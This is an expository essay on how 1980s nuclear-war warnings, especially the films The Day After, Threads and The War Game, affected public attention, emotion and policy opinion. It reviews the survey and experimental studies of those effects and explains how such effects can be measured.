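# What nuclear-war fear messages of the 1980s did to public opinion

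## The nuclear warnings of the 1980s and how their effects can be measured

In the first half of the 1980s, film-makers, scientists and peace campaigners in the United States and Western Europe warned the public about the effects of nuclear war. Two television films, *The Day After* in the United States and *Threads* in Britain, followed ordinary people through an attack and its aftermath. Scientists including the astronomer Carl Sagan predicted a "nuclear winter", in which smoke from burning cities would cool the planet. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by physicists from the wartime bomb project, moved its Doomsday Clock closer to midnight. A mass movement called for a bilateral freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

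Pollsters and psychologists tried to find out how these warnings affected the people who saw and heard them. This is hard because "Did it work?" covers at least seven different questions, and because the warnings came at the same time as events that were frightening in themselves.

### The end of détente

After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union entered a period of détente, or relaxed tension, which began to break down in the late 1970s (Brunet and Fryers, *'Can anybody hear us?'*, 2023). In June 1979 they still signed SALT II, a treaty that would have put further limits on their nuclear weapons and launchers (Bowdoin College course page). At the end of December, Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the only Soviet invasion of a country outside the Eastern Bloc, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan and the U.S. Response,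 1978–1980*. On 2 January 1980, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to postpone action on SALT II and recalled his ambassador from Moscow. *U.S.-Russia detente ends* (HISTORY.com, 2010) treats those steps as the end of détente.

On 12 December 1979, NATO (1979) announced that it would deploy 108 Pershing II launchers and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe, with 572 warheads in all. The ministers pointed to the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile with several warheads that could reach Western Europe, and said that NATO had no land-based equivalent. They paired the deployment with an offer of arms control, which is why historians call it the dual-track decision. Deployment was due to begin in 1983. Becker-Schaum, Gassert and colleagues count more than a million people who protested against the missiles across West Germany that autumn.

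Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981 with a strategy that Brunet and Fryers sum up as "peace through strength". *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of how Americans received *The Day After*, describes how Reagan's military spending came with alarming claims that the Soviet Union had the greater capacity to wage nuclear war. In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for space-based missile defences that was soon nicknamed Star Wars.

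Some of Reagan's appointees argued that Americans could survive a nuclear war. Thomas K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defense, recommended digging ditches and covering them with doors, plastic and dirt, and said that "if there are enough shovels to go around, everyone is going to make it." A Defense Department film advised hiding under a workbench. Overpeck interprets these messages as an attempt to calm a public that the administration's confrontational stance had helped to alarm. Many viewers of *The Day After* had probably already heard officials present nuclear war as something a household could prepare for, so the warnings competed with an official message.

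### A timeline, 1979 to 1987

Most of the dates below come from Overpeck, the freeze campaign history *Calling to Halt*, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. The Clock's minutes to midnight come from the Los Angeles Times' *Atom Scientists Organization Sees Threat of Annihilation Eased* (1988).

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| December 1979 | NATO decides on its new missiles, and Soviet troops enter Afghanistan. |
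| 1980 | The *Bulletin* moves the Doomsday Clock from nine minutes to midnight to seven. |
| 1980 | Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, writes "A Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", the founding text of the freeze campaign. |
| November 1980 | Voters in three western Massachusetts districts endorse a freeze by three to two, in the month that Reagan wins the presidency. |
| 1981 | The *Bulletin* moves the Clock to four minutes. |
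| March 1982 | Of Vermont's 180 towns, 159 pass freeze resolutions. |
| 12 June 1982 | About 750,000 people march to Central Park in New York for nuclear disarmament. |
| November 1982 | Freeze measures succeed in a number of state referenda. |
| October 1983 | Sagan and other scientists announce the nuclear winter prediction. |
| 20 November 1983 | The American network ABC broadcasts *The Day After* to about 100 million people. |
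| New year 1984 | The *Bulletin* moves the Clock to three minutes. |
| September 1984 | The BBC broadcasts *Threads*, a docudrama about a nuclear attack on Britain. |
| December 1987 | The United States and the Soviet Union sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which bans a whole class of missiles; the Clock goes back to six minutes the next month. |

The accounts disagree in places. Brunet and Fryers put the Central Park crowd at one million. Overpeck says the Clock moved to three minutes to midnight in December 1983, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1984), explaining the move, wrote of entering the new year. The difference of a few weeks is unimportant to the history but could matter to anyone trying to match a poll to the announcement.

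A bigger problem is that so many events fell close together in late 1983. On 1 September the Soviet air force shot down a Korean airliner. The European protests peaked in October, the same month as the nuclear winter announcement. In early November, according to Overpeck, the Soviet military nearly mistook a NATO exercise called Able Archer for a first strike, though the public did not know this at the time. *The Day After* followed on 20 November. An American who grew more afraid of nuclear war between August and December had several good reasons, and a survey that asked only how afraid people were could not separate them.

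### What a fear appeal is

Psychologists call messages of this kind fear appeals, meaning messages meant to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat to the audience. Much of the research on fear appeals concerns health, and the usual definitions reflect that. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) defines them by the harm that will come to individuals who do not follow the message's recommendations. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) uses nearly the same definition.

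A warning about tetanus fits the narrower definition well, because the vaccine protects only the person who gets it. Nuclear warnings fit less well, because a missile would kill people who signed the freeze petition along with those who refused. Some warnings also recommended no action. The makers of *The Day After* called it apolitical and, in Overpeck's account, a "public service announcement", whereas Forsberg's "Call to Halt" described the destruction and asked for a specific remedy in the same few pages. The broader definition therefore suits nuclear warnings, and applying results from health campaigns to them needs justification.

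Fear appeals usually convey how bad a threat is, which researchers call severity, and how likely it is to reach the person listening, which they call susceptibility. Tannenbaum and colleagues illustrate susceptibility with two versions of a leaflet on breast cancer. Both give the statistic that one woman in fourteen will develop the disease, but only one adds that the reader also runs that risk. With nuclear war, susceptibility includes both the chance that a war happens and the chance that it kills you if it does. A film about the aftermath may strongly convey the chance of being killed in a war but hardly address the chance of a war happening.

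Tannenbaum and colleagues also distinguish the fear a message depicts from the fear its audience feels. Researchers have often conflated the two, although a frightening script doesn't prove that viewers were frightened. Only 71 of the 248 studies in the review measured fear directly.

Many fear appeals also try to persuade people that something can be done about the threat. Response efficacy is the belief that a recommended action would reduce the threat, for example that a freeze would make war less likely. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry out the recommended action, such as writing to a senator. Appeals about nuclear weapons also involve political efficacy, the belief that citizens' actions can influence what government does. A person may be confident that a freeze would help and that they can write the letter, yet think that nobody in Washington will take any notice of it.

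### Seven outcomes, and why they come apart

A warning might change any of the following.

| Outcome | What it means | What a researcher could look at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | Whether people notice the message, and whether the issue gains salience (how readily and how often it comes to a person's mind) | Audience figures; how often people report thinking about nuclear war |
| Perceived likelihood | How probable a person thinks nuclear war is | Estimates of the chance of war within ten years |
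| Perceived severity | How bad a person thinks it would be | Expected deaths; expected chance of surviving |
| Emotion | Fear, worry, sadness | Self-reported feelings |
| Policy preference | What a person wants government to do | Support for a freeze, or for more weapons |
| Personal action | What a person does about it | Letters, petitions, donations, marches |
| Government policy | What the state does | Budgets, deployments, treaties |

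The table runs from attention through belief and fear to a treaty, but one effect does not necessarily produce the next. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, opens with the example of a friend who has cancer and about a one-in-three chance of dying from it. The friend understands the diagnosis, reports fear if someone asks, and prefers treatment to nothing. But she rarely worries, joins no organisation, and goes on with her normal life. She believes her illness is grave, but that belief has low salience and little effect on her actions. Fiske uses the story to separate beliefs, feelings and actions about nuclear war, and she counts policy preferences among the feelings. The table lists policy preferences separately because dreading a war is different from wanting a particular arms policy.

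Researchers should be careful to distinguish emotion from policy preference. Suppose a film frightens two viewers equally. One concludes that the superpowers must stop building warheads, and the other that only a stronger arsenal will deter Moscow. Both have responded to the warning, but a pollster who averaged their views on the freeze would record no change. Someone can also come to support a freeze because it would save money, without feeling more afraid.

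A message can also have one of these effects without the others. A viewer may decide that nuclear war would be far worse than she had supposed, but no more likely. An official may see the film himself and change his mind while public opinion stays the same. Even solid evidence for the effect in one row is therefore weak evidence for the effect in the row below, which has to be measured separately.

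### Ways of measuring an effect

Researchers have four main tools for this, and each has a characteristic weakness.

In repeated national polls, pollsters ask a new sample of the population the same question every few months or years. These polls are good evidence of whether a country's mood has shifted but poor evidence of why, because anything that happened between two polls could explain the change. They also usually don't separate people who saw a given film from those who didn't.

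A panel study interviews the same people two or more times, so it can show which people changed their views, while a pair of polls shows only that the totals changed. However, some people, often the less interested ones, drop out before the second interview, and the first interview has already made those who stay think about the topic. Like the polls, a panel made up only of viewers also cannot easily separate the effect of what they watched from the effect of outside events.

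A quasi-experiment compares exposed and unexposed groups that were not randomly assigned, such as people who chose to watch a broadcast about nuclear war and people who did not. The comparison group helps account for outside events. But people who chose to watch may well have been more worried or more political beforehand, which could explain a difference between the groups.

In a randomized experiment, researchers assign people at random to see the message or not, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. This is the best tool for establishing cause, but it often takes the message out of its setting. Bigsby and Albarracín note the objection that fear appeals that succeed in a laboratory may not succeed outside one. A student who watches a clip in a classroom misses the weeks of press coverage and the argument at work the next morning, which may have produced much of the broadcast's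 effect. The result also depends on what the comparison group sees. In the experiments that Bigsby and Albarracín collected, that group got no message, a message with no fear in it, or a weaker fear appeal, and it is easier to show an effect against no message than against a milder warning.

Good studies combine these designs. By 1986, the nuclear literature that Fiske reviewed included more than 50 studies going back to 1945. Most were surveys of adults, some were questionnaires for college students, and a few were experiments on students.

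An invented example shows what a comparison group is for. A researcher asks 200 people who plan to watch a film about nuclear war whether they think such a war is likely within ten years. Before the broadcast 40 percent say yes, and a week later 52 percent do. The film seems to have added 12 points. But in the same week arms talks collapsed and the news covered little else. Luckily the researcher had also questioned 200 people who did not watch, and among them the figure went from 30 to 39 percent, a rise of 9 points with no film at all. The estimate of the film's effect is the difference between the two changes:

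(52 − 40) − (39 − 30) = 3 points

Skipping the first round of interviews would also have misled the researcher. Afterwards the viewers stood 13 points above the non-viewers (52 against 39), but they had started 10 points above them. The same invented data can therefore yield an effect of 12, 13 or 3 points, depending on which numbers the researcher collected.

Even the 3-point estimate is uncertain. If the four percentages came from four separate samples of 200, its standard error would be about 7 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. A panel, which questions the same people twice, usually has a smaller error. The subtraction also assumes that without the film, opinion in both groups would have changed by the same amount. But viewers might follow the news more closely than non-viewers and so have reacted more strongly to the failed talks. Non-viewers may also have heard about the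 film from friends and been influenced by it, in which case the subtraction hides part of its effect.

Surveys can miss a warning's effect when most people already hold the view it promotes, a problem researchers call a ceiling effect. If 95 percent of people already say that nuclear war would be a catastrophe, a film can raise that figure by at most 5 points. An unchanged result on such a question is weak evidence that the film did not affect its audience.

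None of the four tools can measure how the warnings affected government policy. A researcher can survey thousands of viewers, but there was only one Reagan administration and one 1987 treaty, and no comparison case in which the network cancelled the broadcast. Historians instead have to work from diaries, memoirs, meeting records and the order of events.

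## The Day After: what the before-and-after studies found

*The Day After* takes place in Kansas City and the university town of Lawrence, Kansas, before and after a nuclear attack. In Overpeck's summary of the plot, a doctor named Russell Oakes and a farming family, the Dahlbergs, go about their lives while a crisis grows in Germany. After the missiles land, the government asks farmers to scrape several inches of contaminated soil off their fields and replant, and the farmers scoff. Squatters kill Jim Dahlberg, his daughter dies of radiation sickness, and in the last scene Oakes, who is also dying, weeps in the ruins of his home.

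The film says almost nothing about policy, and no character takes a political position on nuclear weapons. Supporters of deterrence had thought a reference to the Pershing II missiles inflammatory, and the finished version does not include it. The film-makers went without government help because the Defense Department insisted that the script blame the Soviet Union. The director, Nicholas Meyer, did have a political target, and told journalists that ABC was spending millions of dollars to call Ronald Reagan a liar. But David Gergen, the White House communications director, had a point when he complained that the film showed the horror of a nuclear war but not how to prevent one.

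ABC broadcast *The Day After* on the evening of Sunday, 20 November 1983. It drew 46 percent of households with a television (its rating) and 62 percent of those with a set switched on (its share). The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America* (2023) puts the audience at 100 million out of roughly 234 million Americans. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) says only that it was more than 80 million. Even the lower figure is about a third of the population. Observers had expected tens of millions fewer, and Overpeck thinks the controversy beforehand helped raise the number.

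### The publicity before the broadcast

For weeks Americans heard about the film and the harm it might do them. Freeze campaigners, some of whom had bootleg copies, organised viewing parties and sent out kits with discussion questions. The preacher Jerry Falwell called the film "a pre-emptive strike" against deterrence and demanded equal time on the air. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group that opposed nuclear weapons, appeared on more than 150 television and 100 radio programmes around the day of the broadcast.

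Much of the coverage concerned viewers' mental health. According to *War of the Worlds Revisited* (Daniel, Wolff and Smith, 1987), groups including the American Psychiatric Association and the American Academy of Pediatrics warned of possible psychiatric effects, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency increased its staffing. Some psychiatrists advised people not to watch alone. ABC distributed an eight-page viewers' guide with a list of recommended books. Education Week (1983) reported that one group was giving teachers questions for class discussion, including how the film had made students feel.

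ABC followed the film with a live discussion programme, *Viewpoint*, whose panellists included Carl Sagan, Henry Kissinger and the conservative writer William F. Buckley. Secretary of State George Shultz said on the programme that the film showed why nuclear war was unacceptable, and that American policy had rested on that view for decades. Viewers who kept watching therefore heard the administration's interpretation within minutes of the film's end.

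The film's publicity makes the research harder to interpret. Nearly every American had heard of the film, according to The Bulwark, so if the publicity caused most of the change in opinion, comparing viewers with non-viewers would show a small effect even if the event as a whole had a large one.

### Whom the researchers questioned, and when

Because ABC had announced the broadcast date, researchers could question people before the film aired. Fiske mentions dozens of attempts to measure its impact, and she drew more of the data for her 1986 review from them than from studies of any other subject. Many were small and done quickly, and several appeared only as conference papers.

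*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) describes one of the more ambitious designs, a quasi-experiment. The researchers surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast, questioned the same respondents again afterwards, and compared those who had watched with those who had not.

For *Before and After "The Day After"*, Adams and colleagues (1984) telephoned people across the country in the hours before the film and telephoned others once it had finished. Doing all the interviews in one evening almost rules out interference from other news, but it also means the study could not detect effects that need a night's sleep or a conversation to develop. Crossen and colleagues, including Adams, published the journal version of this research.

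Some researchers studied students, who were easier to reach. Nelson and Slem (1984), in *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, gave university students an 18-item questionnaire twice without telling them its purpose, and waited until after the second round to ask whether they had seen the film. This was sensible, because students who know a study is about a film's effects may give the answers they think the researcher wants. Steyaert and colleagues (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, tested a small group of student viewers before and after the film and gave questionnaires to a larger group of students who had not watched it.

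Miller and Quarles (1984), in *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, telephoned adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, and first asked whether they intended to watch the film. This question lets researchers compare people who planned to watch with those who did, which removes some of the bias from self-selection. Cross and Saxe (1984), in *The Day After*, drew a random telephone sample of 435 people in the Boston area. Daniel and colleagues measured mood immediately before and after the film. Fiske also uses a panel study by Feldman and Sigelman, as well as work by Reser and by Oskamp and colleagues.

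| Study | People questioned | Timing | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schofield and Pavelchak | Members of surveyed households | Two weeks before, and afterwards | Non-viewers in the same survey |
| Adams and colleagues | 510 before, 418 after, nationwide | The evening of the broadcast | The earlier sample |
| Nelson and Slem | 370 students | Eight days before and ten days after | Students who had not watched |
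| Steyaert and colleagues | 63 student viewers | Before and after | 316 students who had not watched |
| Miller and Quarles | 92 before, 232 after, in Knoxville | Before and after the broadcast | Non-viewers and intending viewers |
| Daniel and colleagues | 37 volunteers | Just before, just after and 72 hours later | None |

The timing of the first interview probably explains some of the disagreement between these studies. By the evening of 20 November the publicity had already had whatever effect it would have, so Adams and colleagues measured only what the film added. Schofield and Pavelchak started two weeks earlier, so their results include part of the publicity's effect, along with the effects of other events between the interviews. Three days after the broadcast, the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks on missiles in Europe, and Overpeck notes that the two governments did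 not negotiate about nuclear arms again for more than a year. Anyone whose second interview came after the walkout had a new reason to be gloomy, whether or not they had seen the film.

### Attention

Fiske concludes that the film's largest effect was on salience. Five of the research teams she cites, including Schofield and Pavelchak's and Reser's, found that people reported spending more time thinking about nuclear war afterwards. In a poll by the cable company Warner-Amex, people were also far less likely to say they put the threat out of their minds. Feldman and Sigelman found the largest increase among less-educated viewers.

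Schofield and Pavelchak found that the extra attention to nuclear war faded after several weeks, and Reser found the same. Viewers and non-viewers alike reported more thoughts about nuclear war. Oskamp and colleagues attributed the increase to the general commotion in the media. Feldman and Sigelman's results fit that explanation, because people who had read newspaper articles about the subject or discussed it with others thought about it more.

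Miller and Quarles attributed more influence to the film itself, concluding that watching it caused people to name nuclear issues as a primary concern. But they found no such effect when they asked people to compare their concern about nuclear war with their concern about inflation, unemployment, crime and American military involvement abroad. These results are compatible, because a film can bring a subject to mind without making people more concerned about it than about other problems. Viewers also discussed nuclear issues more than non-viewers did, but Miller and Quarles explained this by selective exposure, meaning that people who were already talking about the subject were more likely to watch.

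I would not rely heavily on the causal claim, since Miller and Quarles had only 92 interviews from before the broadcast. With a sample that small, a percentage near 50 has a standard error of about 5 points, and comparing it with the later group adds more error.

### Images of the aftermath, and the chance of war

The film gave people a bleaker picture of what would follow an attack. According to Fiske's summary of the studies by Feldman and Sigelman and by Oskamp and colleagues, people came away more pessimistic about shelters, medical care, food supplies and social order. They expected fewer survivors, rated their own chances lower and thought it less likely that the country could rebuild. Oskamp and colleagues found that the young and the politically inexperienced were especially likely to say they had learned a lot. Among Nelson and Slem's students, only those who had seen the film had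 become significantly more convinced of the harmful effects of nuclear weapons ten days after the broadcast.

Adams and colleagues, however, found no change in views about how severe a nuclear war would be. The most likely reason is a ceiling effect. About 70 percent of Americans already rated their own chances of surviving as poor, according to Gallup figures cited by Fiske, so answers to a general question about severity had little room to change. Answers about whether there would be enough food had more room, because many people had presumably never thought about it.

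The studies conflict on whether the film changed viewers' estimates of the likelihood of war. Fiske reports essentially no effect, and Adams and colleagues found none on the night of the broadcast. Schofield and Pavelchak report that these estimates changed substantially, though their summary does not give the direction. Overpeck cites a *Time* magazine report of a poll in which people thought war less likely after watching. The national trend doesn't settle the matter. Powell, in a University of Chicago master's thesis, notes that Americans' sense that nuclear war was imminent had peaked in 1982 and was already declining when the film appeared. The null result is plausible, because a film about the aftermath gives viewers little reason to revise their estimate of whether a war will start, but the evidence is too mixed to be sure.

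### Worry, mood and hopelessness

Daniel and colleagues have the clearest evidence that the film upset people while they watched. Of their 37 volunteers, 19 saw it at a Unitarian church, nine in a medical school classroom and nine at home. Before and after the film, they completed a standard anxiety questionnaire of twenty statements about how they felt at that moment, scored from 20 to 80. The average score rose from 40.90 to 54.73. Scores rose for 28 people and fell for four. A mood checklist also showed large increases in depression and hostility.

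Daniel and colleagues compared these results with older experiments on other unpleasant films. Men who watched *The Day After* became more depressed (a rise of 7.00 points) than men in an earlier study who had watched a documentary about a slaughterhouse (4.53 points). But their anxiety rose less (11.23 points) than that of men who had watched a film of accidents in a woodworking shop (14.04 points). The groups of men who saw *The Day After* had only 15 and 13 members, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the film caused about as much immediate distress as other disturbing films.

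Seventy-two hours later, the 19 volunteers who returned a final questionnaire were about as anxious as they had been at the start. Their average anxiety score had risen from 43.75 to 55.50, then fallen to 42.17. With so few people, the differences between the three averages were not statistically significant, and nobody knows why the other 18 dropped out. Thirteen of the original 37 were active in groups that raised awareness of nuclear war, a far higher proportion than in the general public, but their scores did not rise significantly more or less than the others'.

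Viewers' worry about nuclear war lasted longer than their bad mood on Sunday night. Oskamp and colleagues found an emotional impact that lasted at least a couple of weeks, and Nelson and Slem still found more anxiety about nuclear war among student viewers after ten days. In Feldman and Sigelman's study, some people reported more worry, particularly the less educated. Reser's respondents called the film disturbing, frightening, depressing and numbing. Fiske warns that not every researcher found effects on every feeling they asked about.

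Nelson and Slem found a significant increase in anxiety only among students who had watched the film, while Schofield and Pavelchak found that both viewers and non-viewers felt more hopeless and had less desire to survive a nuclear war. The studies measured different emotions in different populations, so both findings may be right. Nelson and Slem's result also does not show that anxiety rose more among viewers than non-viewers. A rise can be significant in one group and not in the other even if both rises are the same size, especially if one group is smaller.

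The warnings may have made the film more upsetting. Fiske describes an experiment by Baumann and colleagues in which widespread expectations of distress probably increased the emotional impact, but she notes conflicting evidence from Schofield and Pavelchak. Cross and Saxe similarly suggested that people who chose to watch may have had a powerful experience because they expected one.

Commentators had worried most about children. For *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986), researchers telephoned a random sample of parents of 3- to 18-year-olds on the night after the broadcast. By the parents' accounts, the film had not upset the children very much overall, and older children were more upset than younger ones. The researchers had predicted this age difference, on the theory that young children respond to what they see on screen and older ones to what it means. Parents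 may miss a good deal of what their children feel, however, particularly when the children are teenagers. In Overpeck's anecdotes, some children said they would rather die than survive a nuclear war, while others wanted to know when the scary part would start.

### Policy opinion

Almost none of the studies found that the film changed what people wanted the government to do. Fiske cites fourteen papers by thirteen research teams and reports no effect on nuclear policy preferences in any of them. The samples ranged from classrooms to the whole nation, and the follow-ups from minutes to months. Views on arms control and defence spending did not change, nor did trust in leaders' handling of war and peace. She adds that 77 percent already supported a mutual freeze.

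Adams and colleagues' poll is the most direct test of the film on a national sample. The film did not change the proportion who supported a mutual freeze or opposed unilateral disarmament, and controlling for age, education, sex and party made no marked difference. If 77 percent supported a freeze, the difference between samples of 510 and 418 would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. The poll therefore rules out a massive shift in opinion, but it could easily have missed one of 4 or 5 points. The other studies reduce that uncertainty because so many of them had similar results, although the small student samples add less than their number suggests.

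One answer did change on the night, and in Reagan's favour. Adams and colleagues asked whether nuclear war was more likely under Reagan or under Walter Mondale, a Democratic candidate for president. About 47 percent refused to pick either man before the film, and 58 percent refused afterwards. This 11-point difference is more than three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it, even though the researchers had asked about several other topics. Crossen and colleagues call it a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. That term may be too strong for what was, strictly, a growing reluctance to link either candidate with war. People who answer the telephone late on a Sunday evening may also differ from those who answer earlier, in ways the controls did not capture.

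The study by Steyaert and colleagues is a partial exception to the general result. They had predicted that viewers would become less inclined to try to stop nuclear war, because the film frightened them without offering a way to remove the threat. Instead, viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards, while students who had not seen the film became more favourable toward nuclear warfare. The researchers suggest that the surrounding discussion led non-viewers to think about nuclear war in less negative terms than viewers did, but they acknowledge that most similar studies did not find this pattern. The study had 63 viewers and its comparison group moved in an unexpected direction, so it is weak evidence of a change in attitude. It is even weaker evidence about views on policy, since a person can dislike nuclear weapons more and still think the country needs them.

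Nelson and Slem's study shows the separation between fear and attitudes to arms control most clearly, because it measured both in the same people. The student viewers became more anxious and more convinced of the weapons' effects, but their attitudes to arms control did not change significantly. A thesis, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, includes a quasi-experiment on *The Day After* in which exposure to the film had no effect on attitudes or behaviour.

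An earlier film, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, had produced much the same combination of effects. Granberg and Faye (1972) studied its impact in 1970. According to Fiske, the film made people more sensitive to the issues of nuclear war, increased their reported anxiety and reduced their desire to survive such a war, but had no effect on their policy preferences. This makes it less likely that the results for *The Day After* were due to the busy news of November 1983 or the film's publicity campaign.

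### Political efficacy and the intention to act

Schofield and Pavelchak objected to how the press had reported the polls. They argued that the polls concentrated on attitudes to government policy, and that people who read about them got the impression that the film had done little. The two researchers found substantial changes in salience, in feelings about nuclear war, in beliefs about survival and in intentions to act. These findings are consistent with the polls on the freeze and defence spending, but they show that a film can affect its audience without changing opinions on policy.

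Schofield and Pavelchak's results conflict with Fiske's review on political efficacy. They found that personal efficacy fell, while Fiske reports essentially no impact on people's sense that they could influence matters of war and peace. Adams and colleagues, who asked about this on the night of the broadcast, found no significant change. Schofield and Pavelchak describe the overall reaction as depressive: people felt more passive about nuclear war, thought themselves less likely to survive it and had less wish to. Fiske wrote three years before their 1989 paper appeared and drew on their earlier reports.

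Two weeks of discouraging publicity could have reduced people's sense of efficacy even though the two-hour film did not, which would reconcile the household survey with the telephone poll. The collapse of the missile talks could also have reduced it. Schofield and Pavelchak favour the publicity explanation, but many of the effects they found appeared in viewers and non-viewers alike, and those effects alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

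The thesis on responses to nuclear war found that people with a greater sense of control over political events were more likely to watch *The Day After*. Because of this self-selection, their sense of control might have looked like an effect of the film in a survey taken only after the broadcast.

Although Schofield and Pavelchak's respondents felt less effective, they were more likely to say that they intended to take part in activities against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film. This is one of the few effects in the survey that seem to come from the film as well as the publicity. But it is easy to tell an interviewer that you intend to act, so the next thing to check is what people did.

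### Calls, hotlines and requests for information

Accounts of the public's response on the night differ. Overpeck writes that thousands of people telephoned, and that the White House received so many calls that its switchboard operators needed a day to tally them. ABC's switchboard operators reported 1,000 calls, most of them supporting the film. Fiske, relying on Schofield and Pavelchak's 1985 article, says there was no flood of calls or letters to the White House, Congress, the networks or the newspapers. Crossen and colleagues investigated communications to the White House, Congress and ABC, along with counselling services and antinuclear groups, and concluded that the film had not mobilised a new crusade against nuclear weapons.

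The accounts can be reconciled. A thousand calls from an audience of 100 million is one call for every 100,000 viewers, which could keep a switchboard busy all evening and still be a negligible political response. Overpeck gives no total for the White House, and a day spent tallying calls could mean several thousand or far fewer. On whether the public mobilised, Crossen and colleagues' conclusion deserves more weight because they looked for a change across several institutions, while the story of the overworked operators covers a single night.

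The predicted panic did not happen. Physicians for Social Responsibility had issued guidelines on whether families should let children or young adults watch, and its members had cleared their schedules for the following day. But the hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls, and an operator in the Washington area said that people seemed to have had "a thoughtful reaction, not a panicked one." Some viewers were badly shaken, including one in Houston who told the *New York Times* about nearly passing out.

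Fiske reports that viewers called an antinuclear toll-free number given on television and contacted Physicians for Social Responsibility and similar groups, mostly to learn more and seldom to join a protest. ABC may have limited this response by refusing to advertise the 800-NUCLEAR Project's telephone number during the film or for 48 hours afterwards. In Lawrence more than 500 people attended a candlelight vigil on the night of the broadcast, but local activists had organised it in advance, and nobody knows how many would have come out for some other occasion.

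## The War Game and Threads: how British audiences responded

The BBC made both of Britain's best-known films about nuclear war. It finished *The War Game* in 1965 and refused to broadcast it, then broadcast the equally bleak *Threads* in 1984. Officials in 1965 had predicted that *The War Game* would harm viewers. The reaction to *Threads* might have tested that prediction, but no controlled study of it appears to exist, and much of the evidence about its effect comes from people recalling it decades later.

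### Why the BBC withheld The War Game

Peter Watkins, a young director, made *The War Game* as a dramatised documentary about a nuclear attack on Kent. On 26 November 1965 the BBC announced that it would not televise the film because it was "too horrifying for the medium of broadcasting", and said it had decided this without outside pressure. Cook (2017), in *Who banned The War Game?*, reconstructs the preceding weeks from Cabinet Office files. The officials in those files worried more about public morale and politics than about the film's horror.

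On 5 September the *Sunday Express* quoted Leonard Lozman, a civil defence officer who had given Watkins technical advice, as predicting that the film would "have a terrible effect on the public morale". Mary Whitehouse, who led a campaign to clean up television, repeated the prediction in a letter to the prime minister, Harold Wilson. At about the same time Lord Normanbrook, the chairman of the BBC's governors, told the Cabinet Secretary, Sir Burke Trend, that the government ought to see the film before the BBC decided. Normanbrook had once held Trend's job and had led Whitehall's secret planning for nuclear war.

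Trend and a few other officials watched the film on 24 September. In a draft memo three days later, he suggested that, compared with other violent films on television, this was not a "horror" film that they could oppose on grounds of public decency. They could then object only that the film was misleading or that showing it would be politically inexpedient. He wrote that showing it might cause "unnecessary and undesirable alarm and despondency" and restart the argument over Britain's nuclear deterrent and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), but he admitted that this objection would be difficult to sustain.

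The government was also reviewing civil defence and wanted to spend less on it. Cook points out that viewers who saw how badly the emergency services coped in the film might have demanded a bigger civil defence budget. The broadcast could therefore have created pressure for disarmament or for more protection, neither of which the government wanted.

Some of those involved did object to the horror. The Home Secretary, Frank Soskice, was personally against showing the film, and his department's note of his views mentions its "horror scenes". Sir Hugh Greene, the BBC's director-general, later said that the film had horrified him even more than it had Normanbrook. BBC's *The War Game*, a page on the corporation's history, treats the risk of shocking and offending audiences as a pre-eminent consideration but not the only one. Greene's chief assistant, Oliver Whitley, thought the BBC had a duty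 to broadcast the film "come hell or high water" because the subject was so important.

Historians still disagree about who was responsible for the censorship of *The War Game*. Chapman (2006), in *The BBC and the Censorship of The War Game (1965)*, argues that Normanbrook made the decision with Greene's support. Cook argues that Whitehall and Wilson played a larger part. Wilson declined to offer a government view but let civil servants give the BBC their own views. He also suggested that the film could be shown with a discussion afterwards to provide "balanced comment". ABC did much the same with *The Day After* eighteen years later.

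### Whether the fear of panic rested on evidence

None of the Cabinet Office papers that Cook quotes mentions suicide, although BBC staff are often said to have believed that *The War Game* would cause mass suicides. *The night the country didn't sleep*, a British Film Institute article for the fortieth anniversary of *Threads*, quotes another supposed official reason, that *The War Game* could cause "considerable distress and a defeatist attitude" among viewers. This wording can be traced to Cook, who used the same words half a century after the event in his own explanation of what officials feared.

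The officials Cook quotes cited no survey, experiment or earlier broadcast to support their fears. Lozman was guessing, and Trend was looking for the most defensible objection. The fear dated back to at least 1955, when Winston Churchill's government threatened to veto programmes that depicted the effects of nuclear weapons too graphically, because they might panic or demoralise the public. The BBC dropped a planned radio programme on the hydrogen bomb and an appearance by Joseph Rotblat, a scientist critical of nuclear weapons, on its current affairs programme *Panorama*. Because the BBC withheld such programmes, it could not find out how viewers would have reacted.

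Many people saw *The War Game* anyway. The British Film Institute handled a limited cinema release from 1966 and took bookings for private screenings. The film won an Oscar in 1967. In the early 1980s, CND and other groups rented it to show in public halls and schools. The BBC finally broadcast it on 31 July 1985, in a season marking forty years since the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In his introduction, the broadcaster Ludovic Kennedy estimated that as many as six million people had already seen the film, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *The War Game*.

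Kennedy's number is hard to check, but even a fraction of it would be a large audience, and someone would have noticed if the film had caused mass panic. However, these audiences were a poor test of what worried officials in 1965, which was the film's effect on a mass television audience with much less warning. People who bought a ticket or went to a CND meeting knew what they were about to see, and many had presumably made up their minds about the bomb. A small rise in suicides would also have escaped notice unless someone had compared death records before and after the screenings.

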